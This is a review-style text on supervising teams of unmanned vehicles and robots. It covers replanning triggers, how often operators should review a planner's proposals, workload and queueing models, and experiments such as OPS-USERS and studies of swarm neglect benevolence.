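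Speed is a weaker reason to repair. Babli and colleagues note that, in theory, repairing a plan can be as hard in the worst case as making a new one. The OPS-USERS planner takes less than a second, so repair would save little time there. Repair is also a poor choice when the old plan no longer serves the mission. If new rules of engagement put destroying hostile boats ahead of searching, keeping most of the search assignments preserves a plan built for the old priorities.

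### Reopening on events or on a clock

Designers also have to decide what starts a replan. The system can replan at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened, or when triggered by a specific event, such as a new task arriving or a bid changing substantially.

Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, compared the two in a simulated rescue with 20 robots and 100 victims at a time. Each of the 50 missions lasted 50 minutes. In the clock version, a robot could start a CBBA negotiation once 100 seconds had passed since its last one. In the event version, it did so if any of these conditions held:

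- it had put together a new bundle of tasks;
- its bid for its main task had changed by more than a set amount;
- it could outbid a task's current holder by more than a set margin;
- too much time had passed since its last negotiation.

The time limit in the last condition grew longer when the robots rarely lost tasks to one another and shorter when they often did.

| Average per mission | Clock | Events |
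|---|---|---|
| Victims rescued | 656 | 636 |
| Negotiations | 566 | 87 |
| Messages | 1,623 | 557 |

The difference in rescues was not statistically significant, so the robots did about as well with 85 per cent fewer negotiations. But the triggers may not fully explain this result. The time limit in the event version could grow to eight times its base setting, and Aznar and colleagues didn't test a robot team with an equally long fixed interval between negotiations. In both versions, a robot with a valid target also kept working on it and considered negotiating only when it had none. This rule, a kind of minimum commitment, may account for much of the good performance. The researchers counted negotiations and messages, not reassignments, so the results don't show how much the plans changed.

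An event trigger doesn't always reduce replanning. Aznar and colleagues also ran a plainer form of CBBA in which any change to a robot's bundle started a negotiation. It negotiated 1,234 times per mission, more than twice as often as the clock version. It rescued only 435 victims, but it also lacked the others' control program, so the trigger may not be the reason. Waiting for important events is a greater disadvantage when there is always another task nearby. With 500 victims at a time, the plainer form rescued 23 per cent more than the event version, but sent about 35 times as many messages.

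The events in *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* trigger only broadcasts, not replans, so an operator would see the same plan changes as under ordinary CBBA.

Releasing new tasks in batches also limits how often they disturb the team, but it delays the tasks. In the batching tests by Lott and Honary, 42 of the 50 targets appeared while four robots were already at work, and the robots kept their current goals and routes when a batch arrived. When a new target appeared about every 13 seconds, using batches of four added 20 to 24 seconds to the average time before a robot reached a target, mostly because targets had to wait for their batch to fill.

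A time limit reduced the delay caused by batching. Under HIPC, the method in which each robot also predicts its teammates' plans, robots took an average of 14 seconds to reach new targets when the system released each one immediately, and 34 seconds when it released them in batches of four. Releasing incomplete batches after ten seconds reduced the average to 21 seconds. In busier missions, with a new target about every 1.7 seconds, the same time limit cut HIPC's computing by 19 per cent and added only 1.4 seconds to the average service time. Batches take longer to fill when tasks arrive less often, so a rule that works well in a busy mission can cause longer delays in a quiet one.

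On a very small processor, batching could even get robots to their targets sooner. In four missions with HIPC, it cut the average time to reach a target from 62 to 38 seconds, because the robots spent much less time computing. A team whose planner is already as fast as the one in OPS-USERS is unlikely to see this gain. No operator took part in any of these tests, so they don't show whether one larger change is easier to follow than four small ones.

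Event triggers can also burden the operator by coming in clusters. If they occur at random, once every two minutes on average, 22 per cent of the gaps between them are shorter than 30 seconds and 5 per cent are longer than six minutes. The short gaps are likely to come when several targets appear together and the operator is already busy. A clock spaces its prompts evenly and can catch a problem that no trigger was designed to detect. A sensible compromise is to use event triggers with a minimum gap between prompts, except in emergencies, and a slow clock as a backup.

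### Which triggers people say they want

Shaikh and Goodrich (2019), in *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning*, asked people directly about triggers. Their robot crosses an area with obstacles and moving enemies, and the operator sets how much speed, stealth and safety matter. When a trigger fires, the robot stops and shows its current path beside a new one, and the operator chooses between them. They compared three triggers:

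- a time trigger fires at regular intervals;
- an intent-mismatch trigger fires when the current path no longer fits the operator's priorities;
- a detour trigger fires when the new path takes a different way round the obstacles.

The mismatch calculation treats the operator's priorities and the path's scores as two arrows and measures the angle between them. If *h* holds the priorities and *O* the scores, the match is

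*h · O / (|h| · |O|)*

Suppose the operator gives speed a weight of 0.3 and stealth 0.7, and the path scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for stealth. The match is a perfect 1. If an enemy moves closer and the stealth score drops to 0.2, the match falls to 0.84, which may be low enough to set off the trigger. But if both scores halve, to 0.15 and 0.35, the match is still 1. The path is now half as good in both respects, but the trigger isn't set off because the balance between the scores hasn't changed.

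Fifty online participants looked at three still images for each trigger. For each image, they rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked at that moment and how likely they would be to recommend the new path. Both scales ran from 1, the most favourable answer, to 5. The time trigger averaged 2.87, the intent-mismatch trigger 1.82 and the detour trigger 1.81, and the difference between the time trigger and each of the others was statistically significant. The six ratings that Shaikh and Goodrich list for the mismatch trigger average 2.01, not 1.82, but that is still clearly better than the time trigger.

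The ratings varied a lot within each type. One of the time-trigger images scored 2.04 for being asked and 1.92 for the new path, better than one of the mismatch images, which scored 2.30 and 2.54 (lower is better). People who liked being asked also tended to recommend the new path, so they may have been judging whether the new path looked better rather than whether the trigger fired at a good moment. If so, a time trigger that happened to fire when a better path was available would be rated just as well.

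The survey of still images couldn't measure how disruptive interruptions would be, because participants had no other work to interrupt. They didn't experience a whole mission, so they couldn't get tired of frequent alerts or discover that a trigger had missed something important. Their answers didn't affect the robot, so the ratings don't show whether any trigger would lead to better decisions. There was only one robot, so participants didn't have to work out how a change to one vehicle's plan affected the others. The study gives a reason to try event triggers with people who are supervising a real or simulated team, but it doesn't yet justify removing time-based triggers.

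### Choosing a restriction

| Method | What it keeps fixed | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | The whole plan, until a new one is sufficiently better | Gains below the threshold | Small opportunities expire one by one, or build up into one large change |
| Partial reset | The tasks with the highest bids | Some plan quality, compared with a full reset | A released task is the one a vehicle is about to reach, or a good plan requires moving a protected task |
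| Freeze window | Assignments due soon | A slower response to urgent tasks | Vehicles keep switching beyond the window, or an urgent task appears inside it |
| Minimum commitment time | Each vehicle's latest choice, for a set period | Time spent on a task that has lost its value | The first choice was wrong and no exception applies |
| Plan repair | The undamaged parts of the plan, or the resources it has booked | Longer or lower-scoring plans | The mission's aims have changed, or the repair protects actions that nobody relies on |
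| Batching of new tasks | The set of tasks the vehicles know about, until a batch is ready | Waiting time for each new task | Tasks arrive slowly and the batch has no time limit |
| Event trigger | The plan, until a specified change occurs | Sensing, and careful choice of triggers | The triggers miss a change, or several fire together when the operator is busy |
| Clock | The plan, between set times | Unnecessary replans in quiet periods, and delays in busy ones | Something urgent happens just after a replan |

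## How the review interval trades operator workload against an outdated plan

Even if a designer damps or restricts changes to the plan, the operator still has to review a new plan from time to time. Each review takes the operator away from other work, but the approved plan becomes increasingly outdated between reviews. A simple model with invented figures illustrates this tradeoff, although real operators don't quite fit its assumptions.

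### The time budget

Suppose that a review takes 15 seconds and that other duties, such as identifying targets and answering the command centre, fill 30 per cent of the operator's time. If the operator reviews a plan at every prompt, the budget looks like this:

| Review interval | Time spent on reviews | Total with other duties |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 80% |
| 45 seconds | 33% | 63% |
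| 120 seconds | 12.5% | 42.5% |

The last column is the operator's utilization, the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, measured it in OPS-USERS as the time people spent comparing schedules, creating search tasks, identifying targets, approving weapons and dealing with messages. Time spent watching the map didn't count, so an operator at 70 per cent utilization has only the other 30 per cent of mission time to see what the vehicles are doing.

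A common rule of thumb is that operator performance tends to drop when utilization passes about 70 per cent. If each review takes 15 seconds and other duties fill 30 per cent of the operator's time, the shortest interval within that limit is 15 / (0.70 − 0.30), or 37.5 seconds. Reviews every 30 seconds would exceed the limit, while reviews every 45 seconds would stay just within it. If other duties filled half of the operator's time, the shortest interval would be 75 seconds.

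### How firm the 70 per cent threshold is

*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to air traffic control. In 1978 D. K. Schmidt modelled a controller's work as a queue and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 per cent.

Simple queueing theory gives much the same picture. If tasks arrive at random and their lengths vary widely around an average of *s*, a new task waits on average

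*wait = s · u / (1 − u)*

where *u* is utilization. With 15-second tasks, the wait is 28 seconds at 65 per cent, 35 at 70, 45 at 75 and 135 at 90. The curve gets steeper all the way up, but nothing special happens at 70 per cent.

Experiments with people have produced the same figure of 70 per cent. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, and those who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. Lee and colleagues note that the figure appeared again in 2010, when operators worked with planning algorithms to control several drones.

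Lee and colleagues' own experiment found a gentler decline. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. Each stretch began with a break of 7.5 to 30 seconds, after which the student worked continuously until they had been busy for 90 per cent of the stretch. On the line fitted to the results, the error rate rises from about 28 per cent at 30 per cent utilization to 33 per cent at 70 per cent and 36 per cent at 90 per cent. But utilization always rose with the time since the last break, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment also didn't compare a whole session at 50 per cent utilization with one at 80 per cent.

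Seventy per cent is therefore better treated as a warning level than as a sharp threshold. How the work is spread out also matters. Lee and colleagues point out that an operator can reach 70 per cent over 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for six, or by taking many short pauses. They found no sign that the effects built up from one stretch to the next, at least in trials of up to 20 minutes. This suggests that designers should look at the busiest minutes as well as the mission average.

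### The cost of an old plan

Long intervals are better for the time budget, but that budget doesn't count the new tasks waiting for the operator's approval. Suppose one new task appears every minute and the team loses 1 point a minute for each waiting task. One minute after a review, the team is losing 1 point a minute, and after two minutes it is losing 2. For each minute the plan ages, the rate of loss rises by *a* points per minute (here *a* = 1), so it averages *aT*/2 over a review interval of *T* minutes.

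Each review also has a cost *c*, the value of what the operator could have done instead. If the operator's time is worth 2 points a minute, a 15-second review costs 0.5 points. Spread over the interval, that is *c*/*T* per minute, so

*average cost = aT/2 + c/T*

The cost is lowest where its slope, *a*/2 − *c*/*T*², is zero, which gives

*best T = √(2c/a)*

With these figures, the best interval is √(2 × 0.5 / 1), or one minute.

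| Review interval | Loss from the old plan, per minute | Cost of reviews, per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 45 seconds | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 60 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 120 seconds | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Doubling or halving the best interval adds only 25 per cent to the total that the model minimises, so a designer can use rough estimates of *a* and *c*. The model also predicts that a middle setting does best, and Hart gives 45 seconds as the best condition in the experiment that compared prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds. This is weak support for the model, because the invented figures could have put the minimum almost anywhere.

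In a busy mission, the formula can give an interval too short for the operator to keep up with. If four new tasks appear every minute, the best interval drops to 30 seconds, which would take utilization to 80 per cent. Waiting 37.5 seconds instead keeps utilization at 70 per cent and raises the total that the formula minimizes by only 2.5 per cent. However, new targets also need identifying, so the operator has less time for reviews when the plan is going out of date fastest.

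### Larger changes take longer to review

Suppose the operator checks every changed assignment, and a review takes 5 seconds plus 2.5 seconds for each change. A plan with four changes takes 15 seconds to review, as before, and one with twelve takes 35. With twelve changes, the loss from each review rises from 0.5 to about 1.2 points, and the best interval rises from 60 to 92 seconds. If the interval stayed at 60 seconds, reviews would fill 58 per cent of the operator's time and utilization would reach 88 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at 92 seconds.

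This calculation applies when the planner makes twelve changes at every review, however recent the last review was, as it might if it were reacting to noise. Changes that real events call for build up with time, so they add to the workload but don't affect the best interval. If events call for two changes a minute, checking them takes an average of 5 seconds per minute whether the operator sees two at a time or ten.

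With a longer review interval, the operator checks fewer unnecessary plan changes but still has to check those the mission requires. If the planner made fewer unnecessary changes, reviews would be shorter and the operator could look at the plan more often.

### Switching to the plan and back

The model includes only the 15 seconds the operator spends on a review. It leaves out the time needed to break off from another task beforehand and to work out afterwards what has happened on the map.

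*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, defines switching time as the time between the end of one interaction with a vehicle and the start of the next. In that time the operator assesses the team and decides which vehicle to deal with. Switching time also includes periods when the operator is only monitoring, because the researchers couldn't distinguish monitoring from switching without knowing what the operator intended.

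Suppose the operator takes 5 seconds to switch into a review and 5 to switch out. A 15-second review then takes 25 seconds in total. The shortest interval that keeps total busy time within 70 per cent rises from 37.5 to 62.5 seconds, and the interval with the lowest cost rises from 60 to about 77 seconds. Reviews every 30 seconds become impossible, because they and the other duties would take 113 per cent of the operator's time.

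A utilization log would probably miss some of this, because it doesn't distinguish an operator who has just closed the plan and is searching the map for the armed drone from one who is watching the drone. A system can therefore record 65 per cent utilization while the operator has almost no time to monitor anything.

### Tasks that have to wait

Reviews also delay other tasks. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, represents the operator as a single server who handles one event at a time while the rest queue. Some events come from the vehicles, such as an image to identify, and some from outside, such as a new threat. Others come from the operator, who may decide to replan without a prompt.

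The queueing formula above gives a 15-second task an average wait of 60 seconds if the operator reviews the plan every 30 seconds, 26 seconds if reviews come every 45 seconds, and 11 seconds if they come every 120. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that reviews arrive at random and regular prompts don't. Nehme's simulations predicted longer waits once the variation in event handling times passed 40 per cent. A planner that usually changes one assignment but occasionally changes twelve would create that kind of variation.

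Busy operators also take longer to notice that something needs doing. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell (2008), starts from a simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle:

*capacity = NT/IT + 1*

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to restore it. If a drone can run alone for two minutes and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person could handle nine drones. Counting the time vehicles spend waiting cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, which would reduce the nine drones to three. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting.

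Nehme assumed that this delay follows a U-shaped curve, with long waits when the operator is very busy or has too little to do. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, tested the link between utilization and delay with 74 participants and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when utilization was high. Adding this relationship to the simulation improved its fit to the data and its predictions for other vehicle teams. The burden of a review therefore rises as the operator gets busier, although the staleness formula treats it as constant. This is another reason to avoid very short intervals.

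Averages can also hide a rush at the end of a mission. Crandall and Cummings (2008) describe a simulated rescue in which 64 participants sent vehicles into a maze to collect objects and had to get the vehicles out before time ran out. In the basic condition, the score was highest with four to six vehicles. With eight, rerouting and replanning surged in the last minute, when operators realised that they had sent in too many vehicles, and it was often too late to save them. A designer could not have assumed that a review interval that was comfortable for the first seven minutes would also suit the eighth.

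### When prompts are rare

At the other extreme, the operator may have almost nothing to do. Hart tested this with four-hour missions in OPS-USERS. Thirty-nine participants, three to a room, each supervised a separate team of four vehicles. Software failures left usable data from 30. Each participant received prompts every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart slowed the vehicles to a tenth of their usual speed and made one hidden target available each hour. Participants could use the internet on a second screen, read, eat, use their phones and talk to each other. They received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

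The staleness formula suggests that such long intervals were reasonable. If one new target arrives each hour instead of one task each minute, the best interval in the worked example rises from one minute to nearly eight. If slower vehicles also make each minute of waiting a tenth as harmful, it rises to about 24 minutes.

The system sent only 8 to 24 review prompts in the whole mission, but participants made an average of about 190 unprompted reviews each, or one every 76 seconds. They also created about 180 search tasks each on their own initiative, and probably made many of the extra reviews to add these tasks to the plan.

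The prompt interval had little effect on how busy participants were. Required work took up 2.4 per cent of the time with prompts every 10 minutes, 1.7 per cent with prompts every 20 and 1.6 per cent with prompts every 30. Total utilization averaged 11.4 per cent and did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants' self-assigned work totalled about 23 minutes, so even if they had spent all of it on the extra reviews, each review would have lasted only about seven seconds. That is half the time assumed in the model, perhaps because each plan contained so little to check.

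The extra work didn't keep the operators' attention on the mission. Video recordings showed that they focused on the display for 34 per cent of the time, divided their attention for 22 per cent and were distracted for 44 per cent. Focused attention fell by about 20 percentage points between the first hour and the third, then levelled off.

More than a third of participants destroyed both hostile targets, while five destroyed neither. The winner focused on the display 75 per cent of the time. The runner-up spent much of the mission in a political argument but looked back at the display about 42 times an hour. Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily harm performance, contrary to the U-shaped assumption. But the three groups ended up equally busy, so the experiment could not compare different low levels of workload as intended.

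People with higher utilization found and destroyed targets more effectively, but their vehicles tracked targets slightly less well: tracking was 0.64 points lower for each extra percentage point of utilization. Hart attributes this to frequent intervention disrupting the planner's tracking assignments. These are correlations among about 30 people, and tracking averaged 97 per cent, so the loss was small. Still, if Hart is right, a review can make the team perform worse even when the operator has time to spare, because accepting a new plan may disturb vehicles that were doing well under the old one.

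## Experiments on how often operators are asked to review a plan

The model of review costs predicts that operators can review a plan too often or too seldom, and that a wide range of intervals in between should work about equally well. Three analyses published between 2010 and 2012 bear on this prediction. They draw on two experiments, both run in OPS-USERS, the simulated search for moving targets. In the first, the experimenters fixed how often the system prompted operators to look at a new plan. In the second, operators could change the setting themselves. Both experiments varied the prompt interval, but neither controlled churn, the number of assignments that each new plan changed.

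### Prompts at fixed intervals

Cummings and colleagues published the first experiment in 2010. After about half an hour of training, 31 participants each supervised the vehicles in three ten-minute sessions, one with prompts every 30 seconds, one every 45 and one every 120. The order varied from person to person. Participants were asked to evaluate a new plan at each prompt but could also open one at other times.

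Rapid replanning led to high workload and poorer overall system performance. In a summary of the experiment two years later, Clare and colleagues attribute both effects to the higher rate of prompts. Every operator worked at all three settings, so the difference can't be due to one setting having better operators. The result agrees with the time budget, in which frequent reviews leave too little time for other duties.

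But only nine of the 31 participants, whom the researchers called "consenters", reviewed plans when prompted. The other 22 were either "dissenters", who essentially ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed some of them. "Consenter" refers only to when participants reviewed plans, and consenters still changed about a third of the plans they looked at.

The consenters, who answered every prompt, performed significantly better than the rest and had lower workload. Operators who ignored the prompts were busier because they still replanned on their own. Opening the plan every 20 seconds, for example, is more work than waiting for a prompt every 45 seconds. Cummings and colleagues found that operators who disregarded the prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

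Most participants did not review plans at the interval at which they were prompted. According to Clare and colleagues, even at the longest setting people generally could not wait the full 120 seconds between reviews, possibly because they were bored. The actual review intervals therefore differed less across the three settings than the prompt intervals did, and the experiment can't show what would have happened if everybody had waited two minutes.

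It also can't show that following prompts improves an operator's performance. The experimenters assigned the intervals, but participants chose whether to follow the prompts. Consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience had negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Gamers may have been better at a fast task on a screen. Some people may also have had good reason to ignore the planner. About 35 per cent of participants found it frustrating, and Clare's master's thesis quotes one as saying that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

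Cummings and colleagues saw implications for choosing and training operators. If game-playing is the real cause of the consenters' success, selecting people like them might still work, but training others to obey the prompts might not. To test whether obeying the prompts helps, an experimenter could lock the replan button between prompts for half of the participants, chosen at random.

### Nine collaborators and one obedient operator

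In 2012 Cummings and colleagues reanalyzed the same sessions to see how much human judgment adds to the planner's work. They kept only the nine consenters, whom they now called collaborators, and compared them with one person who played a fully obedient operator in 27 new trials, nine at each prompt interval. This person opened the plan at every prompt and accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never created a search task.

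The table gives the results with their *p* values. A *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The researchers counted *p* values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Collaborators against the obedient operator | Overall effect of the prompt interval |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more (*p* < 0.001) | Not significant (*p* = 0.171) |
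| Targets found | Up to 50% more (*p* < 0.001) | Not significant (*p* = 0.628) |
| Time targets were tracked | No measurable gain | – |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference (*p* = 0.974) | Not significant (*p* = 0.272) |
| Collaborators' utilization | – | Not significant (*p* = 0.080) |

People helped with searching, where they could notice that the vehicles were neglecting part of the map or should return to an area already covered. At every interval, the collaborators found over 20 per cent more targets than the obedient operator. They also searched a clearly larger area at 30 and 45 seconds, but not at 120. They did not measurably improve tracking, which the planner managed 79 to 99 per cent of the time. An operator could affect tracking only indirectly, mainly by helping to find lost targets again.

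#### Did the interval matter?

The overall tests showed no effect of the prompt interval, but some pairwise comparisons showed differences. Collaborators searched less area (*p* = 0.002) and found fewer targets (*p* = 0.046) when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. Neither measure differed significantly between the 45- and 120-second intervals.

Statisticians usually treat a pairwise difference with caution when the overall test finds nothing, but the overall test here was probably weak. Each collaborator worked at all three intervals, so the most sensitive method would compare each person's sessions with one another. The tests that Cummings and colleagues report have 2 and 24 degrees of freedom, which reflect how many independent observations a test uses. Those values fit 27 sessions by 27 different people, whereas nine people measured three times would give 2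 and 16 for the collaborators' utilization. If the analysis treated the sessions as separate people, ordinary differences in skill would have made a real effect of the interval harder to detect.

The pairwise results therefore deserve some weight. They suggest that prompts every 30 seconds were too frequent for good searching, even among willing operators, and that search performance differed little between intervals of 45 and 120 seconds.

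Workload may be only part of the reason. The collaborators were busy for an average of 44 per cent of the time (± 7 points), far below the 70 per cent warning level. If each review had taken 15 seconds, as the time budget assumed, prompting them every 30 seconds instead of every two minutes would have added 37.5 points to their utilization. An increase that large should have been easy to see, so their reviews probably took much less than 15 seconds.

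#### Why long intervals look good for searching

The obedient operator's results suggest another reason. This person did almost no work at any setting, yet the vehicles searched more area when the interval was longer. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to the vehicles spending their spare time searching while new track and neutralise tasks waited for approval. If a hostile boat appears at a random moment between prompts and the operator waits for the next prompt, the boat's task is delayed by an average of 15 seconds at the shortest setting and one minute at the longest.

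The vehicles therefore searched some of the extra area at the 120-second interval because their plan was out of date. The delay didn't significantly reduce the number of hostile targets destroyed, but the sessions lasted only ten minutes, which left little time for it to have an effect. If hostile boats can escape during a mission, a designer who chose the interval by area searched alone would make it too long.

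#### How far the 50 per cent generalises

The researchers selected the nine collaborators after the experiment, based on their behaviour, and already knew that these nine had outperformed the other 22 participants. "Up to 50 per cent more targets" is therefore an estimate of what a good collaborator can add, not what a typical participant added. Cummings and colleagues warn that operators who refuse to collaborate can make the system perform worse.

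The experiment also can't separate the effects of two kinds of help. Collaborators modified about 30 per cent of the planner's proposals and created their own search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. If most of the benefit came from the search tasks, a designer could keep it with far fewer plan reviews, provided that new search tasks reached the vehicles without a review.

### A dial for the prompt interval

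Because so many people had ignored the fixed prompts, Clare and colleagues gave operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 took part, 16 of whom had used the test bed in an earlier experiment. Each supervised three 15-minute missions in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds, for a total of 87 trials.

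Operators used the dial in 54 of the trials, or 62 per cent. Two operators never used it. In the trials where operators used the dial, they changed the setting 2.4 times on average. They were most likely to change it when it started at 120 seconds.

#### Did the starting value shape the choice?

Clare and colleagues conclude that operators chose intervals close to the one they were given, which they call a framing effect. The settings differed significantly with the starting value, both averaged over each mission (*p* < 0.001) and at the end (*p* = 0.041). However, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, a conference abstract by the same three researchers (Maere, Clare and Cummings) on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that operators favoured particular intervals regardless of the starting value.

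The published averages help to reconcile the two statements. The last column below is calculated from the others, leaving out the four trials that ended with the prompts turned off:

| Starting interval | Operators who left it alone | Average final setting, everyone | Average final setting, those who moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 71 seconds | 105 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 81 seconds | 112 seconds |
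| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 94 seconds | 83 seconds |

Operators who moved the dial showed no tendency to stay near its starting setting. Those who began at 30 or 45 seconds finished with longer intervals, on average, than those who began at 120. Over the whole mission, operators who moved the dial averaged about 95 seconds whatever the starting setting, assuming that the ten trials the researchers excluded from that average were spread evenly across the starting settings.

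Most of the framing effect therefore seems to come from people who never changed the setting. This still matters to designers because many operators will keep the default, but it doesn't show that a default changes what people want. The averages don't identify a single preferred interval either, because the final settings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 seconds, and a few very long ones probably raised the averages. More experienced operators tended to finish with longer intervals, though the difference fell just short of significance.

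#### Operators reviewed at their own pace

The starting value had no significant effect on how often people opened a plan (*p* = 0.466), only on how much they differed from one another. The standard deviation of the average review interval was 6.5 seconds when prompts started at 30 seconds, 9.5 when they started at 45 and 13.0 when they started at 120. Frequent prompts seem to have led everyone to review at a similar, rapid pace, while rarer prompts allowed some people to review quickly and others slowly.

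Clare and colleagues write that the setting people chose aligned closely with how often they reviewed plans. The correlation was significant but modest, at 0.325. Squaring it gives about 0.11, so the setting accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the rank order of review intervals. The rest had other causes, perhaps the arrival of targets or a habit of checking.

In Hart's four-hour missions, operators made far more unprompted reviews than prompted ones, so reviewing depended even less on the prompts. People open the plan for reasons unrelated to a prompt timer, such as a newly created search task or a suspicion that the current plan has gone wrong. A designer who wants fewer reviews would also have to address those reasons, for instance by letting a new search task go straight to the vehicles.

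#### A puzzling difference in performance

The starting value had little effect on operators' behavior but was strongly associated with mission performance. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds (*p* < 0.001 for all three differences). The area searched did not differ significantly across starting values.

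Higher workload can't easily explain this. Utilization did not differ significantly between starting values (*p* = 0.318), and operators rated their own workload at 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8 out of 5. The average review interval was also about the same. The alerts may have distracted operators, since an unchanged 30-second setting produces 30 alerts in 15 minutes and a 120-second setting only seven. If so, operators who chose longer intervals should have performed better, but the setting they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance.

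The first few minutes, before operators had changed the starting interval, may have mattered most. Alternatively, the scenarios may not have been equally hard. Each of an operator's three missions used a different scenario. Clare and colleagues describe the scenarios as similar in difficulty and varied the order of the starting intervals, but they don't say whether they also rotated the scenarios among those intervals. If one scenario always started at 30 seconds and had targets that were harder to find, the results would look the same.

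The researchers read the experiment as confirming that rapid prompts harm performance and that a 45-second interval works best. Its results agree with the first experiment's on the 30-second interval. However, the 45-second interval clearly did better only on the number of hostile targets destroyed, and it was the middle of only three intervals tested, so it shouldn't become a general standard.

The conference abstract also reports that more replanning led to more targets destroyed but poorer tracking. This is compatible with the lack of correlation between chosen settings and performance, because the settings concern prompts, while the abstract's finding concerns plan reviews. Maere and colleagues describe the replanning as the cause, but operators decided how much to replan, so differences between missions could also explain the result. A mission with many hostile targets gives an operator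 more reasons to replan and more targets to destroy, and it leaves the vehicles less time for tracking.

#### What the dial achieved

Giving operators the dial did not improve performance overall. Clare and colleagues argue that it helped operators regulate their workload, because shorter fixed intervals between prompts made them busier in the first experiment, while shorter starting intervals did not in the second. This is plausible, but no group in the second experiment worked without a dial. The missions were also 50% longer than in the first experiment, and many of the operators already knew the system. Some of them may have already learned that they could ignore a prompt, which would regulate workload just as well.

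### Shorter intervals in a busier mission

A later experiment, described in Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), tested prompts at fixed intervals under a heavier load. Thirty-one operators each ran two ten-minute OPS-USERS missions, one with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45. Compared with another experiment in the thesis, there were twice as many targets to find (20), the vehicles moved five times as fast, and the operators received 71 per cent more messages.

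Identifying targets, answering messages and other duties outside scheduling took up about 45 per cent of the operators' time. To be busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, an operator could spend at most 7.5 seconds on plan reviews and search tasks in each 30-second cycle, or 11 seconds in each 45-second cycle.

Operators could not keep to the 30-second interval between prompts, and their average utilization was above 70 per cent for almost the whole mission. With prompts every 45 seconds, it exceeded 70 per cent only briefly at the start. Operators also reviewed plans more often with the shorter interval. A fixed prompt rate can evidently set the pace of reviews to some extent, unlike the dial's starting value.

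Despite the extra work, the mission results did not differ significantly between the two settings. Clare takes this as support for the idea that each intervention becomes less useful once an operator is overloaded. The extra reviews may also have had little to offer because a plan only 30 seconds old rarely needs changing. They took up the operators' spare time, which would have left them less time to handle an emergency.

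Rapid prompts were associated with worse performance in the first experiment, but here the more frequent prompts did no detectable harm despite a heavier load. None of these experiments gives a reason to prefer a 30-second interval to a 45-second one.

Clare found a similar pattern in data from another simulation, in which pairs of operators supervised 24 rescue robots. The robots searched a building on their own, but an operator could take manual control of one at a time. Clare grouped the trials by how often operators took control. Those who rarely did found significantly fewer victims than the others. Those who took control most often did no better than the middle group and reported more time pressure. Operators again chose how much to intervene, so the data can't prove that the middle level is best. Driving a robot by hand is also a much closer form of control than reviewing a task list.

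### When waiting helps

In all of the OPS-USERS work, the main drawback of an extra review is that it takes up the operator's time. Research on robot swarms has identified another drawback, which arises even if the operator has nothing else to do. A swarm needs time to settle after each command, and a new command can arrive before it has settled. The term "neglect benevolence" describes cases in which the swarm does better if the operator leaves it alone for a while before intervening.

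Neglect time, which is used to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, sets an upper limit on the time between interventions. Neglect benevolence implies that there is sometimes also a lower limit.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people each guide 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m field to look for 40 targets. The main command was a direction of travel. Each robot registered the direction with a random error, then corrected it by averaging its heading with its neighbours' once every two seconds. Each new command introduced new errors, so the robots had to align their headings again. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a swarm that broke apart was of little use.

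Participants worked under three conditions. In one, commands and the robots' positions arrived without delay. In another, both took 10 seconds to arrive, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after giving it. The third had the same delay but added a display that predicted where each robot would be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
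| Direction commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

A higher connectivity figure means the robots stayed better linked to one another. With a delay, operators waited to see the effect of each command before giving another. They gave about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues regard this as considerable support for neglect benevolence.

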